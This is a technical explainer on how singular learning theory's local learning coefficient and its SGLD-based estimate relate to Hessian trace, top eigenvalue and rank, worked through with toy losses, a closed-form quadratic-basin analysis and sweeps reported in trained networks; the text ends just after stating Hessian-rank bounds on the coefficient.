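# Learning-coefficient estimates compared with Hessian trace, top eigenvalue and rank in trained networks

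## What the learning coefficient and the Hessian statistics measure

A neural network computes its predictions using many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes them step by step to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network predicts. The training loss is the average over the training examples, while the population loss is the average over the whole distribution they came from. A test set gives an estimate of the population loss, which can't be computed exactly. Every setting of the parameters has a loss, so the loss can be pictured as the height of a landscape with one horizontal axis per parameter. Training leaves the network somewhere low in that landscape. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at any point during training.

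Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in the 1990s that networks in broad, flat basins of the loss should generalize (do well on new data) better than networks in sharp ones. The usual measures of flatness come from the second derivatives of the loss, which make up a matrix called the Hessian. A newer measure, the local learning coefficient (LLC), comes from singular learning theory, the branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give identical predictions. Researchers use both the Hessian measures and the LLC to judge how complex a trained network is, to find stages in its training and to predict its test error. Functions of two or three variables are enough to show how what the LLC measures differs from what the Hessian measures capture.

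### Curvature: trace, top eigenvalue and rank

Write w for the parameters, ℓ(w) for the loss and δ for a small change to the parameters. To second order,

ℓ(w + δ) ≈ ℓ(w) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where g is the gradient (the slope in each parameter) and H is the Hessian. With d parameters, H is a d × d table whose entry in row i and column j is the second derivative of the loss with respect to parameters i and j. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so to second order H alone determines how the loss rises. Because H is symmetric, there are always d perpendicular directions along which the loss bends independently. The curvatures along them are the Hessian eigenvalues h₁, h₂ and so on. A step of length t along a direction with curvature h changes the loss by about ½ht², and at a minimum no h is negative.

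The Hessian trace is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, or equivalently of its diagonal entries. Adding independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² to every parameter at a minimum raises the loss on average by about ½σ² times the trace. The top eigenvalue, often called sharpness, is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. The Hessian rank is the number of independent directions with non-zero curvature.

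A direction with zero curvature is degenerate. The loss may be exactly constant along it, as when a parameter has no effect on the output, or it may rise more slowly than a quadratic, like w⁴, whose second derivative is zero at w = 0. The Hessian has a zero eigenvalue in both cases, but the learning coefficient differs between them, and most of the differences between the two measures stem from this.

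### Volume: the learning coefficient

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, localized Watanabe's theory to a single minimum. Take a minimum and a small ball around it, choose a tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters in the ball whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. As ε goes to zero, that volume follows a law of the form

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

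The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. The multiplicity m, a whole number, adds a logarithmic correction that disappears when m is 1, as it often is. The constant c depends on details of the basin. A lower λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly as the tolerance tightens, so the minimum is more degenerate.

In information terms, specifying the parameters precisely enough to keep excess loss below ε takes λ more bits each time ε is halved. The theory came from a Bayesian interpretation. With n training examples, a region's free energy, which determines how much posterior probability it receives, is n times the training loss at the minimum plus λ log n plus smaller terms. If two basins fit the data equally well, the one with the lower λ therefore has the higher posterior probability once n is large enough. Lau and colleagues suspect a similar bias toward lower λ in networks trained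 by gradient descent but do not claim to have proved it.

For an ordinary bowl in three parameters, aw₁² + bw₂² + cw₃² with a, b and c positive, the set with loss below ε is an ellipsoid with half-axes √(ε/a), √(ε/b) and √(ε/c). Its volume is (4π/3) ε^(3/2) / √(abc). The learning coefficient λ is the exponent of ε, so it is 3/2 whatever a, b and c are, and the curvatures affect only the constant factor. By contrast, the bowl's Hessian trace is 2(a + b + c), which can be any positive number. In general, a quadratic bowl with positive curvature in all d directions has λ = d/2, half the parameter count. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to warn against picturing a low λ as a "broad basin", since widening a quadratic bowl doesn't change λ.

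### Small losses with exact answers

Each independent quadratic direction contributes ½ to λ. A direction in which the loss rises like w⁴ contributes ¼, and a direction that doesn't affect the loss contributes nothing. The loss w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ therefore has λ = ½. Rescaling confirms this. Substituting w = ε^(1/4)u turns the condition w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ < ε into u₁⁴ + u₂⁴ < 1, which doesn't depend on ε, so the area where the loss is below ε is proportional to ε^(1/2), and the exponent is λ.

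The loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero along both axes. Inside the square where both parameters lie between −1 and 1, the loss is below ε when |w₁| is below √ε/w₂². Integrating over w₂ gives an area of 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2), and the ε^(1/4) term dominates for small ε, so λ = ¼. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the area where the loss is below ε is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ for the quadratic bowl w₁² + w₂², 4 × 10⁻⁴ for the quartic w₁⁴ + w₂⁴, and 0.08 for w₁²w₂⁴.

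All second derivatives of w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ and of w₁²w₂⁴ are zero at the origin. Both functions therefore have the zero matrix as their Hessian there, so any statistic computed from the Hessian has the same value at both minima.

For a product of even powers, λ is one over the largest exponent, and m is the number of variables with that exponent. In w₁²w₂², both variables have exponent 2, so λ = ½ and m = 2. Integrating over the same square confirms the logarithm, giving a leading term of 2√ε log(1/ε). The general theory depends on this rule because Heisuke Hironaka's theorem on resolution of singularities guarantees changes of variables that turn any analytic loss, locally, into products of powers. The exponents then give λ, after an adjustment for how the change of variables stretches volume. Finding the right change of variables for an actual network is very hard, so exact values are known for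 only a few families of models.

The loss (w₁w₂ − 1)² shows the opposite failure, where the Hessian changes and λ does not. One can think of it as the loss of a network with one input, one hidden unit and no nonlinearity, which multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂ and has to learn to return the input unchanged. Every point on the curve w₁w₂ = 1 has zero loss and computes the same function. On that curve the Hessian has diagonal entries 2w₂² and 2w₁² and off-diagonal entries 2. Its trace is 2(w₁² + w₂²), which is 4 at (1, 1) and 200.02 at (10, 0.1). The rank is 1 at both points because the loss stays at zero along the curve, so the top eigenvalue equals the trace.

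In the coordinates u = w₁w₂ − 1 and v = w₁, the loss is u² and does not depend on v, so λ = ½ everywhere on the curve. Lau and colleagues prove more generally that λ is unchanged by any smooth, smoothly invertible change of variables, because such a change multiplies small volumes by factors that stay between two positive constants, which cannot alter the exponent. The volume at any fixed ε does change, so the invariance holds only in the limit. Muta and Imaizumi (2026) recall in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* that earlier work had shown that reparameterization can change eigenvalue-based flatness arbitrarily. This is the main theoretical complaint against the trace and the top eigenvalue, but it does not apply to the exact rank at a minimum.

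| Loss | Minimum | Trace | Top eigenvalue | Rank | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aw₁² + bw₂² + cw₃² | origin | 2(a + b + c) | twice the largest of a, b, c | 3 | 3/2 |
| w₁² + w₂², with w₃ unused | origin | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ | origin | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | origin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | origin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| (w₁w₂ − 1)² | (1, 1) | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| (w₁w₂ − 1)² | (10, 0.1) | 200.02 | 200.02 | 1 | 1/2 |

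The second and third rows, one with an unused parameter and the other with two quartic parameters, have the same λ but different ranks, so λ is not the finer measure in every respect. Neither number determines the other, but Muta and Imaizumi prove that the rank can never exceed 2λ.

A network with a low λ can still compute a complex function. Lau and colleagues built a model with one parameter w between 0 and 1 whose output is w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity and f₂ is a random lookup table. If the identity is the right answer, the solution is at w = 1, the loss near it is quadratic, and λ = ½. If the lookup table is the right answer, the solution is at w = 0, the loss grows like w¹⁶, and λ = 1/16. By this measure, the lookup table is much simpler than the identity. λ describes how precisely one has to set the parameters of this particular model, and the same two functions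 could rank the other way round in another model.

### Estimating λ in a large network

In a network with millions of parameters nobody can measure V(ε) directly. Lau and colleagues estimate λ from how much the loss rises when the parameters move about at random near a checkpoint w₀. Their estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled parameters − loss at w₀).

The samples come from a probability distribution proportional to exp(−nβℓ(w) − ½γ‖w − w₀‖²), where ℓ is now the training loss and β is an inverse temperature. The effective sample weight nβ sets how strongly the loss constrains the samples, and the localization strength γ sets how strongly they are kept near w₀. The γ term replaces the ball in the definition of λ.

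A short calculation, leaving out the γ term and assuming m = 1, shows why the formula should return an exponent. If the volume with excess loss below u grows like u^λ, the volume in a thin shell around u grows like u^(λ−1). The distribution weights that shell by exp(−nβu), so the excess loss follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ). Multiplying by nβ leaves λ, and the constant c and the curvatures cancel. Lau and colleagues justify the formula through the free energy and set β to 1/log n, a choice taken from Watanabe's work on estimating free energies.

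Drawing the samples is the expensive part. The standard tool is stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011. It looks like ordinary training with noise and a leash. Starting from w₀, each step computes the gradient on a small random batch of data and adds

½η × (−nβ × gradient + γ(w₀ − w)) + Gaussian noise of variance η

to the parameters, where η is the step size. The gradient term pushes the loss down, the γ term pulls back towards the checkpoint, and the noise spreads the samples out. After discarding some early steps, one averages the losses along the way. The batch losses are already there from the gradient computation, so the averaging costs nothing extra. For a language model of about 3 million parameters, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 separate chains of 200 steps at every checkpoint, which took about 200 hours on one A100 graphics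 processor over the whole training run.

Mathematicians have derived the true learning coefficient for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinearity. Lau and colleagues compared λ̂ with this true value in networks of up to 100 million parameters and found close agreement, both at minima they constructed and at points found by training. No true value is available for the image classifier ResNet18, and they advise using λ̂ there only to compare networks that differ solely in the factor under study. The next section covers how much λ̂ changes with γ and nβ.

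### Estimating the Hessian statistics

The full Hessian H of that 3-million-parameter model has 9 trillion entries, but its trace and top eigenvalue can be estimated without writing it down, using only products Hv with vectors v. Each product is the gradient of the single number g·v, where g is the gradient of the loss and v is held fixed. *PyHessian* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2019), which describes a widely used software package, reports that computing one such product takes as much computation as one backpropagation, the routine that computes an ordinary gradient.

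Hutchinson's estimator approximates the trace of the Hessian H by averaging vᵀHv over many random vectors v, whose entries are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each vᵀHv is the sum of all H_ij v_i v_j. The diagonal terms add up to exactly the trace because v_i² = 1, while each off-diagonal term averages to zero because it is as likely to be positive as negative. The average therefore converges to the trace as the number of vectors grows. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) used 100 vectors per checkpoint in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*.

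Power iteration estimates the top eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying a random vector v by H and rescaling it to length one. Each multiplication stretches the component along the most curved direction more than the others, so v turns towards that direction and vᵀHv converges to its curvature. The method finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, which can differ from the top eigenvalue only when there is strong negative curvature. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) is a recent example of its use. Researchers who want more than one eigenvalue tend to use the Lanczos algorithm, a refinement of power iteration. *Flatness-Aware Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2025) uses it to report up to the 50 largest eigenvalues of a ResNet-34 image classifier, along with a Hutchinson estimate of the trace.

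Hoogland and colleagues name scalability as an advantage of the LLC because the compute it required grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, whereas the full Hessian grows with the square of that number. This comparison holds for the full matrix, but Hutchinson's estimator and power iteration use Hessian-vector products without forming it. A hundred of these products take less compute than the 4,000 gradient steps of the language-model LLC estimate if the batches are of similar size.

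Rank is harder to measure than the trace or the top eigenvalue. A computer almost never returns an eigenvalue of exactly zero, so rank has to be estimated by counting the eigenvalues above some cutoff, and the count depends on the cutoff. This matters in neural networks because many eigenvalues can be at or near zero. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2016) computed the exact Hessian of a small digit classifier after training and found that it was extremely singular, and that adding hidden units made it more so. For networks too large for an exact computation, Yao and colleagues estimate the density of eigenvalues instead, but their method spreads each eigenvalue into a narrow bell curve, so near zero it can't distinguish flat directions from slightly curved ones.

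A soft rank avoids a sharp threshold by counting each direction as h/(h + c), which is close to 1 when the curvature h is far above the cutoff c and close to 0 when it is far below. The formula comes from David MacKay's work on the effective number of parameters. At a minimum of the loss, the soft rank never exceeds the true rank, but it brings back some of the trace's dependence on scale. For (w₁w₂ − 1)² with c = 10, the soft rank is about 0.29 at (1, 1) and 0.95 at (10, 0.1), although the exact rank is 1 at both points.

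### Checkpoints are not minima, and samplers do not take limits

The exact values above all apply at a minimum, and λ is also defined in the limit as ε goes to zero. Measurements on real checkpoints meet neither condition, and this causes different errors in learning-coefficient estimates and Hessian statistics.

At the end of training, the Hessian usually still has some negative eigenvalues, which correspond to directions in which the loss curves downward. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017) found them to be orders of magnitude smaller than the large positive ones and interpreted them as a sign that the algorithm had not yet reached a local minimum. *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019) trained one network to different losses by varying the batch size and learning rate, and found that the sum of the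 negative eigenvalues grew in magnitude in proportion to the loss. Negative eigenvalues should therefore be a small problem late in training but a larger one early on, which makes it harder to track these measures throughout training.

Positive and negative curvatures cancel in the trace. Cullen and colleagues give the example of x² − y², a saddle whose trace is zero even though its curvature is 2 in one direction and −2 in the other. A falling trace can therefore mean either that the basin is flattening or that negative curvature is growing. Some methods assume that the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) does so because its estimates on language models require a square root of the Hessian.

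The Hessian's rank can change even a small distance from the minimum. For example, the Hessian of w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ has rank 0 at the minimum, (0, 0). At (0.1, 0.1) both eigenvalues are 0.12, so the rank is 2 unless the cutoff for counting an eigenvalue as nonzero is above 0.12.

Away from a minimum, the sampler can also drift to parameters with a lower loss than the checkpoint. The average loss then falls below the starting loss and λ̂ becomes negative, which the true λ never is. A strong enough pull toward the checkpoint prevents this. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training that way, but they find it surprising that the procedure works far from a minimum and leave the explanation open. One possibility they suggest is that the estimate describes a different landscape, in which the current parameters are at a critical point. If so, λ̂ in mid-training is reproducible,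 but no theorem justifies it.

The learning coefficient is defined in the limit of small loss, but a sampler estimates it at a finite loss. For example, the one-parameter loss w⁴ + 10⁻⁶w² has λ = ½, because the quadratic term dominates close enough to zero. It dominates only where the loss is below about 10⁻¹², so a sampler that works at losses around 10⁻⁴ will return something near ¼. A Hessian rank computed with an eigenvalue cutoff of 10⁻³ also misses the quadratic term. The sampler's temperature and the rank's cutoff each set a resolution, and a comparison between λ̂ and the rank can depend on whether the two resolutions match.

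λ also depends on the size of the neighbourhood. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that enlarging the ball cannot raise λ, because a region's λ is the lowest λ of any minimum inside it. For the loss w₁²w₂⁴, λ at the point (0, ½) is ½ in a small ball but ¼ in a ball that reaches the origin. Muta and Imaizumi remove the ambiguity in theory by letting the radius shrink to zero. The sampler has no radius, only the pull γ. Lau and colleagues conjecture, with support from their experiments, that for suitable γ this soft pull leads to the same coefficient as the ball.

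The pull also ties λ̂ to the Hessian more closely than the definitions suggest. Both λ̂ and the trace come from perturbing the parameters and averaging the rise in loss. The trace uses Gaussian noise of equal size in every direction, while λ̂ uses perturbations that are larger where the loss is flat and smaller where it is steep. As the pull's strength γ grows, the shape of the loss affects the samples less, and λ̂ becomes a multiple of the trace when γ is very large.

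## A quadratic basin where the estimate can be computed by hand

If the loss around a checkpoint is exactly a quadratic bowl with the checkpoint at the bottom, the estimate λ̂ has a closed formula in the Hessian eigenvalues, the localization strength γ and the effective sample weight nβ. The estimate equals half the Hessian rank when γ is small and a multiple of the Hessian trace when γ is large. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the formula, which can be derived in a few lines.

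Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the displacements from the checkpoint w₀ along the Hessian's principal directions. The loss is ℓ(w₀) + ½ Σ h_i x_i², so the distribution that the sampler aims for is proportional to

exp(−½ Σ (nβh_i + γ) x_i²).

This is a product of independent Gaussians with mean zero. The Gaussian in direction i has variance 1/(nβh_i + γ), so the loss rises along that direction by ½h_i/(nβh_i + γ) on average. Multiplying by nβ and summing over the directions gives

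λ̂ = ½ Σ nβh_i/(nβh_i + γ).

The formula assumes an infinitely long chain, vanishingly small steps and exact gradients. Each direction with positive curvature adds ½ to the true λ but less than ½ to λ̂, so λ̂ is always too low in a quadratic basin. Dividing the numerator and denominator of each term by nβ gives h_i/(h_i + c), where c = γ/(nβ). λ̂ is therefore half the soft rank of the Hessian with cutoff c, and multiplying nβ by ten has the same effect as dividing γ by ten.

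### From the rank to the trace

If γ is far below nβh for every non-zero curvature h, each of those directions contributes almost ½ and λ̂ is close to half the rank, which is the true λ. If γ is far above nβh even for the top eigenvalue, every denominator is close to γ and λ̂ ≈ nβ × trace/(2γ). With γ that large, λ̂ correlates with the trace because of how λ̂ is computed, whether or not the trace has anything to do with degeneracy.

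This example has four directions with curvatures 100, 1, 0.01 and 0, and uses nβ = 100. The rank is 3, so λ = 1.5, and the trace is 101.01. The table shows the formula's results at five values of γ. The numbers in the table and in the two-basin comparison that follows were calculated for this report.

| γ | Cutoff γ/(nβ) | λ̂ | λ̂ with every curvature doubled | nβ × trace/(2γ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
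| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1.495 | 1.497 | 505,050 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.245 | 1.331 | 5,050 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.750 | 0.841 | 50.5 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.255 | 0.343 | 0.505 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.046 | 0.084 | 0.051 |

At γ = 1, the direction with curvature 0.01 lies on the cutoff and contributes ¼ instead of ½, which accounts for nearly all of the shortfall from 1.5. Doubling every curvature does not change the rank or the true λ, but it raises that direction's contribution to ⅓. The two stiffer directions already contribute almost ½ each, the maximum, so they barely change. At γ = 100,000, the same doubling raises λ̂ by a factor of 1.8, and about 99% of λ̂ comes from the top eigenvalue.

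Changing γ can also reverse the ranking of two basins. Suppose basin A has a single curved direction with h = 100, and basin B has ten with h = 1. The true values of λ are ½ and 5. With nβ = 100 and γ = 1, λ̂ is 0.50 for A and 4.95 for B. With γ = 100,000 it is 0.045 for A and 0.005 for B, so B looks simpler despite having ten times the rank. The two estimates cross at γ = 1,000. Using the same γ for two checkpoints therefore guarantees the right order only if γ is small enough for both.

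*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) relies on a theorem of Watanabe's that makes the estimator asymptotically unbiased at a particular inverse temperature β, and *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) notes that the theorem also covers constant multiples of 1/log n. In a quadratic bowl, however, any value of nβ works if it is large compared with γ/h for the softest direction that should count.

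### Soft rank and well-determined parameters

Ji and colleagues point out that the sum in the formula is MacKay's effective number of well-determined parameters. MacKay's setting was Bayesian, with a Gaussian prior over the weights, and the pull towards the checkpoint is mathematically a Gaussian prior too. Without any data, each coordinate would have variance 1/γ. The loss reduces this to 1/(nβh + γ), and the share of the variance that it removes is

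1 − γ/(nβh + γ) = nβh/(nβh + γ),

which is the term in the sum. A direction counts fully if the data pin it down much more tightly than the prior does, and hardly at all if the prior does most of the work.

This quantity has several names. *Flatness After All?* (Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron, 2025) calls it the soft rank and lists "statistical dimension" and "effective number of dimensions" as alternatives. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) uses "effective dimensionality" and describes it as the number of parameters that the data determine. In 1991, John Moody proposed a similar quantity for choosing between regression models, using the covariance of the gradients instead of the Hessian.

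Shoham and colleagues set the soft rank's cutoff to the coefficient of weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is part of the training objective. They prove that the soft rank tends to the exact rank as this coefficient goes to zero, and they propose the soft rank as a predictor of the generalization gap. In λ̂ the cutoff comes from the sampler instead, so changing γ to stop a chain from diverging also changes the cutoff.

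This suggests a control for any comparison between λ̂ and the Hessian: compute half the soft rank with c = γ/(nβ) at the same checkpoint and subtract it from λ̂. In a perfectly sampled quadratic basin the difference is zero, so any nonzero difference comes from imperfect sampling or from features of the loss beyond its second derivatives. Comparing λ̂ with the raw trace or a thresholded rank can't distinguish these effects from a mismatch of cutoffs. Ji and colleagues include this control in their measurements by evaluating the loss and its quadratic approximation on the same random draws.

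### Chains that stop too early

A chain starts at the checkpoint, with no spread at all, and needs time to reach the variances assumed above. The approximation that follows is this text's own elementary derivation. Write a = nβh + γ for one direction and η for the step size. Each SGLD step multiplies x by 1 − ½ηa and adds noise of variance η, so for small steps the variance V changes by about η − ηaV per step. Starting from zero, after t steps it is

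V = (1 − exp(−η(nβh + γ)t)) / (nβh + γ).

The direction's contribution to λ̂ at step t is ½nβhV. While the exponent is small, this is close to ½ηt × nβh, which is proportional to the curvature and doesn't depend on γ. When the pull γ is strong, the contribution is ½nβh/γ, which is the same expression with 1/γ in place of ηt. A short chain therefore gives an estimate roughly proportional to the Hessian trace even when γ is tiny.

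Running the chain to convergence takes many steps because the stiffest direction limits the step size. In the example with nβ = 100 and γ = 1, the direction with h = 100 has a ≈ 10,000, and the chain diverges if η exceeds about 0.0004. The direction with h = 0.01 has a = 2, so at η = 0.00001, well below that limit, its variance needs about 50,000 steps to get 63% of the way to its final value. After 2,000 steps this direction contributes 0.010 instead of 0.25, and doubling its curvature would roughly double that contribution. The whole estimate is then 0.94, compared with 1.245 for an infinitely long chain and a true λ of 1.5.

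Ji and colleagues give the exact version for finite steps, with the losses averaged over the whole run. Early steps lower that average further, so practitioners discard a burn-in period.

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used nβ = 30, γ = 0.01 and η = 0.00005, after a grid sweep over η and nβ on a few training runs and checkpoints. Each chain ran for 4,000 steps, with the first 2,500 discarded. The pull toward the starting point sets a curvature cutoff of γ/(nβ), about 0.0003. But η times the number of steps reaches only 0.2 by the end of the chain, so in a quadratic bowl the directions with curvature well below roughly 0.2 would still be spreading when sampling stopped. Run length would therefore set the effective cutoff, several hundred times higher than γ/(nβ). The study chose its burn-in from plots of the loss along the chain. A flat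 trace rules out a large remaining rise in the loss, but a slow rise spread over many low-curvature directions could go unnoticed.

### Sweeps of γ and nβ in trained networks

Where λ is known, researchers can choose settings whose estimates match it. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) did this with deep linear networks, varying the inverse temperature from 10 to 10,000 and γ from 0.01 to 1,000,000 on logarithmic scales. The ratio of the two, and so the cutoff, varies by eleven orders of magnitude. Settings that recover λ in one network may not recover it in another, because a cutoff below all the non-zero curvatures of a small linear network may fall in the middle of a transformer's spectrum.

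Ji and colleagues studied how the quadratic formula goes from tracking the Hessian's trace towards tracking its rank in Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter language model with 154 released training checkpoints. They perturbed 144 components one at a time, each either an attention head or one of the blocks between attention layers. They replaced the usual loss with the divergence between the perturbed model's predictions and the checkpoint's own, which makes the checkpoint an exact minimum and the Hessian there equal to the Fisher information matrix. They estimated this matrix's spectrum for every component and checkpoint, so they could evaluate the formula at any nβ/γ without running a sampler.

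At the final checkpoint, λ̂ and its trace approximation agree for nβ/γ up to about 10 and begin to diverge near 100. The median ratio of λ̂ to the trace approximation is 0.58 at 1,000, 0.28 at 10,000 and 0.04 at 1,000,000. These thresholds apply only when each weight is measured relative to the typical size of the weights in its tensor. Between 10,000 and 1,000,000, λ̂ still grows roughly as the 0.6 power of nβ/γ. It does not level off at a rank over this range because the spectrum has no gap, so raising nβ/γ lowers the cutoff and continues to include more directions.

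The choice of regime also affected what the geometric measures seemed to track. By removing or altering components and observing the predictions, Ji and colleagues had separately identified 26 that carry out a bracket-matching task. For these 26, changes in the Fisher trace between successive checkpoints correlated with changes in the effect of removing the component (median partial rank correlation 0.56). With λ̂ at nβ/γ = 1,000,000 in place of the trace, the median was 0.09 for these components and 0.47 for the other 118. Ji and colleagues explain that the bracket-matching components grew stronger along directions the data already constrained, which raises the curvature, and so the trace, without adding to the number of constrained directions.

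Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, varied the strength of the pull, γ, in five small networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The largest neighbourhood radius was eight times the smallest, which makes γ 64 times weaker. λ̂ rose between epochs 40 and 100 in every network at every radius, and the average rise was about nine times larger at the largest radius (417) than at the smallest (47.5). For a quadratic bowl, the rise should have grown 64-fold in the trace regime and stayed the same in the rank regime, so the observed increase lies between the two. Some of that increase may have other causes, because the checkpoints were not exact minima and the sampler's step size stayed fixed while γ changed.

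Lau and colleagues recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10 when there are problems with the chains, and warn that a larger γ makes the sampler insensitive to the local geometry. In a quadratic basin, some sensitivity remains because λ̂ becomes a small multiple of the Hessian trace. But λ̂ shrinks in proportion to 1/γ, so it may be too small to measure when sampling is noisy.

### What the quadratic formula leaves out

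Many checkpoints lie on a slope. For one direction with h = 1, nβ = 100 and γ = 1, the formula gives λ̂ = 0.495 when the checkpoint is at the minimum. If the checkpoint is 0.1 away, the sampler moves towards the minimum, and an exact expression from Ji and colleagues gives λ̂ = −0.005. The checkpoint's excess loss is 0.005, which nβ multiplies by 100, so the estimate falls by 0.5.

Tightening the pull is a common remedy, and it doesn't always work. An expansion in Cai implies that for large γ

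λ̂ ≈ (nβ/γ) × (½ trace − nβ‖g‖²),

where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient at the checkpoint. The sign no longer depends on γ, so if the gradient is large enough λ̂ stays negative however strong the pull. A stronger pull does help when the slope lies along soft directions, where a loosely held sampler could slide a long way, while most of the curvature lies elsewhere. At Cai's main setting, the second smallest of four radii, λ̂ in the MNIST networks averaged −3,161 after one epoch of training and turned positive between the eighth and ninth.

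Cai's alternative multiplies the variance of the sampled losses by (nβ)². In theory it has the same limit λ, and it doesn't require the loss at the checkpoint. In a quadratic basin it gives ½ Σ (nβh_i/(nβh_i + γ))², again a soft count. It can't be negative, but a slope at the checkpoint still increases it, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean the basin is less degenerate.

Chains can also leave a genuine minimum. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), chains that started at high-loss critical points escaped to lower-loss states when the step size was badly chosen. The study discarded any chain with more than 5% of its samples below the starting loss. Its estimates for low-loss critical points were close to the theoretical values. Lau and colleagues suggest smaller steps, shorter chains or a stronger pull, and note that the first two risk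 exploring too little. In the formula, a shorter chain and a stronger pull both raise the cutoff.

Large step sizes bias λ̂ upward. At a finite step size η, the variance in a direction settles at 1/(nβh + γ) divided by 1 − ¼η(nβh + γ), so the directions with the highest curvature can each contribute more than ½ to λ̂. Cai tested this at two step sizes on the one-parameter loss w², where λ = ½. The theory predicts estimates of 0.526 and 0.556, and the sampler returned 0.528 and 0.555. The excess over ½ comes from the discretization and would remain in an infinitely long chain.

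Gradients from small batches add further noise. If the batch gradient has variance s² along a direction, then by this text's own calculation the noise multiplies the sampler's variance there by about 1 + ¼η(nβ)²s². Shoham and colleagues prove that the covariance of single-example gradients equals the Hessian when a model is calibrated and its errors are uncorrelated with the derivatives of its outputs. For batches of m examples, s² is then about h/m, so the noise correction is nβ/m times the step-size correction. It is negligible at nβ = 30 and m = 1,024. With 60,000 training examples and β = 1/log n, nβ is about 5,450, so for batches of 500 the noise correction is about eleven times the step-size correction. Lowering nβ reduces this error, but it also raises the cutoff unless γ falls with it.

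All of these effects except the escape to lower loss can occur in a perfectly quadratic basin, and they make λ̂ a less reliable measure of curvature. λ̂ can also differ from curvature because of quartic directions, along which the Hessian is zero at the minimum. For a loss of w⁴, the quadratic formula gives a contribution of zero, but direct integration with nβ = 100 gives 0.24 at γ = 1, close to the correct ¼, and 0.023 at γ = 100. For very large γ, the contribution is about 3nβ/γ², which shrinks faster than that of a quadratic direction, so a strong pull makes λ̂ less sensitive to the directions that distinguish it from Hessian measures.

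The loss w₁²w₂² also has a zero Hessian at the origin, where λ = ½. Cai derives λ̂ for a pull centred on the origin as approximately ½ − 1/(log(16nβ/γ²) − 0.577). At nβ = 10,000 and γ = ¼ this is 0.43, which is clearly below ½ but far from the 0 that the quadratic formula gives. Because of the logarithm, the estimate approaches ½ so slowly that reaching 0.49 at the same γ would require nβ of about 10⁴¹.

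How much such terms matter in a large network depends on how far the samples move from the checkpoint. Ji and colleagues defined a region around each Pythia-1B checkpoint where the model's predictions stay nearly the same. Within that region, at nβ/γ = 10,000, the quartic part of the loss changed λ̂ by a median of only 0.032%, so the estimate was almost equal to half the soft rank. Ordinary SGLD chains left the region. At standard settings they moved each weight by several times its typical size, and when the pull toward the checkpoint was strong enough to hold them in place, the loss had almost no influence on the samples. Across checkpoints, estimates from the chains that left the region were associated with the quartic coefficient of a component's loss (partial rank correlation 0.50) but not with its Fisher trace (−0.07).

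## Hessian rank against the learning coefficient in linear and grokked networks

At an exact minimum, the Hessian rank r confines the true learning coefficient λ to a range. For a model with d parameters,

r/2 ≤ λ ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/4.

The lower bound is an older result. The upper bound comes from a blog post, Bushnaq's *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient* (2024). Bushnaq could find no such bound in the literature. Each curved direction adds exactly ½ to λ, and the d − r directions without curvature add between 0 and (d − r)/4 in total.

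### Why the bounds hold

Near a minimum, a smooth change of variables separates the curved directions from the rest. Up to an additive constant, the loss becomes

u₁² + … + u_r² + f(v),

where v stands for the other d − r variables and all second derivatives of f are zero at the minimum. When a loss is a sum of functions of separate variables, their learning coefficients add. λ is therefore r/2 plus the learning coefficient of f, which can't be negative, and this gives the lower bound. If f is constant, the minima form a smooth surface, the loss curves upward in every direction off that surface, and λ is exactly r/2.

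The upper bound depends on how fast f can rise. The function f has no third-order terms, because a cubic changes sign when v does, and the loss would then drop below its minimum on one side. So f rises no faster than some multiple of the fourth powers of its variables. A box with sides proportional to ε^(1/2) in the curved directions and ε^(1/4) in the others therefore fits inside the region with excess loss below ε. The box's volume is proportional to ε^(r/2 + (d−r)/4), and the region is at least that large, so λ can't exceed this exponent. Bushnaq applies the same rescaling to Watanabe's free-energy integral. If the fourth-order terms of f vanish too, the 1/4 in the exponent becomes 1/6.

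The toy losses from the first section fall at both ends of the range and in the middle.

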